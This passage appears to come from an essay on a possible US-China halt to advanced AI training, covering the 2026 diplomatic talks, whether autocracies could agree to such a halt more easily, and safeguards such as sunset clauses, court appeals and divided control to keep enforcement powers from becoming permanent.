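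Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should keep AI under human control. On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone stifle the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says the United States will keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Those restrictions would make a halt easier to verify, because they concentrate chips in fewer countries, but they also give Beijing reason to suspect that any American proposal is meant to keep it behind.

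As of early December, the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other. Neither has publicly agreed to declare its data centres, admit inspectors or limit training. The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Would two autocracies agree more easily?

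An American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and the Senate never approved the missile treaty that Jimmy Carter signed in 1979. AI companies would lobby against a halt and sue over it. If the United States became an autocracy, its ruler could agree to a halt directly with China's, and each could close their country's AI labs within days.

Authoritarian rulers would have less reason to believe each other, though. A ruler who can sign an agreement without a legislature's approval can break it the same way, and no free press would expose him. Much would also depend on both rulers staying in power. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Hitler and Stalin reached their pact of August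 1939 after only a few days of direct negotiation, and Germany broke it 22 months later by invading the Soviet Union.

Argentina and Brazil offer a more hopeful example, though not of autocracies accepting inspection. Both had secret nuclear programmes under military rule, and their generals signed a cooperation agreement in 1980. But the two countries created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites only in 1991, after both had returned to elected government. The Soviet Union did accept inspectors as an autocracy, but under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was already loosening controls at home.

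Two autocrats might find it easiest to agree on a halt for everyone else. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union sponsored a treaty that let five countries, including themselves, keep nuclear weapons while most others agreed not to acquire them. A similar deal on AI could close private laboratories and deny chips to other countries while both powers' army laboratories carried on. That would be state capture in two countries at once, and each ruler would help protect the other's monopoly.

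### Keeping a halt from becoming permanent

Temporary bans often last past their first deadline. Germany first responded to Fukushima by shutting down its oldest reactors for three months, and most of them never restarted. An AI halt would be especially easy to extend, because nobody knows how to prove that a new model is safe.

A time limit is the obvious safeguard against enforcement powers becoming permanent, but in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher prefers a moratorium, which stays in place until society finds a compelling case for lifting it, to a pause that ends automatically. Countries can meet both concerns by separating the limit on training from the powers used to enforce it. The limit could last until the countries agree to raise it, while the authority to search buildings and seize chips expired every two years unless the legislature voted to renew it.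 Renewal should not be left to the president. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency declared in September 2001, whereas some of the surveillance powers Congress granted after the same attacks lapsed in March 2020 because Congress failed to agree on an extension.

Courts could protect individual companies and researchers if judges could hear appeals within weeks and order officials to return chips they had seized without good reason.

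**Divided control** would keep any one official from using a surveillance system alone. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system operates, and showing each official only the information a decision requires. For AI, one agency could count chips, another could investigate violations, and neither would run a laboratory. International nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way. They report violations to their governing board, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council, but they have no police force.

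Whether the halt covers **the state's own laboratories** matters as much as any of these. A government that is allowed to keep training models while everyone else stops has a strong reason never to end the halt.

Governments would also need to plan how to end a halt. If chips kept improving at their earlier pace, a given sum would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years. Belrose warns that lifting a ban all at once would then cause a sudden jump in what AI can do. Governments could instead raise the limit in small steps and test the models at each one, though this would keep the enforcement agency in place for longer.

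Most of these safeguards depend on institutions that an autocracy lacks. Its legislature will renew whatever the ruler wants, and its courts will not order the government to return chips it has seized. Only foreign inspectors could check on such a government from outside, and a treaty about AI would entitle them to count its chips but not to find out how many political prisoners it holds.
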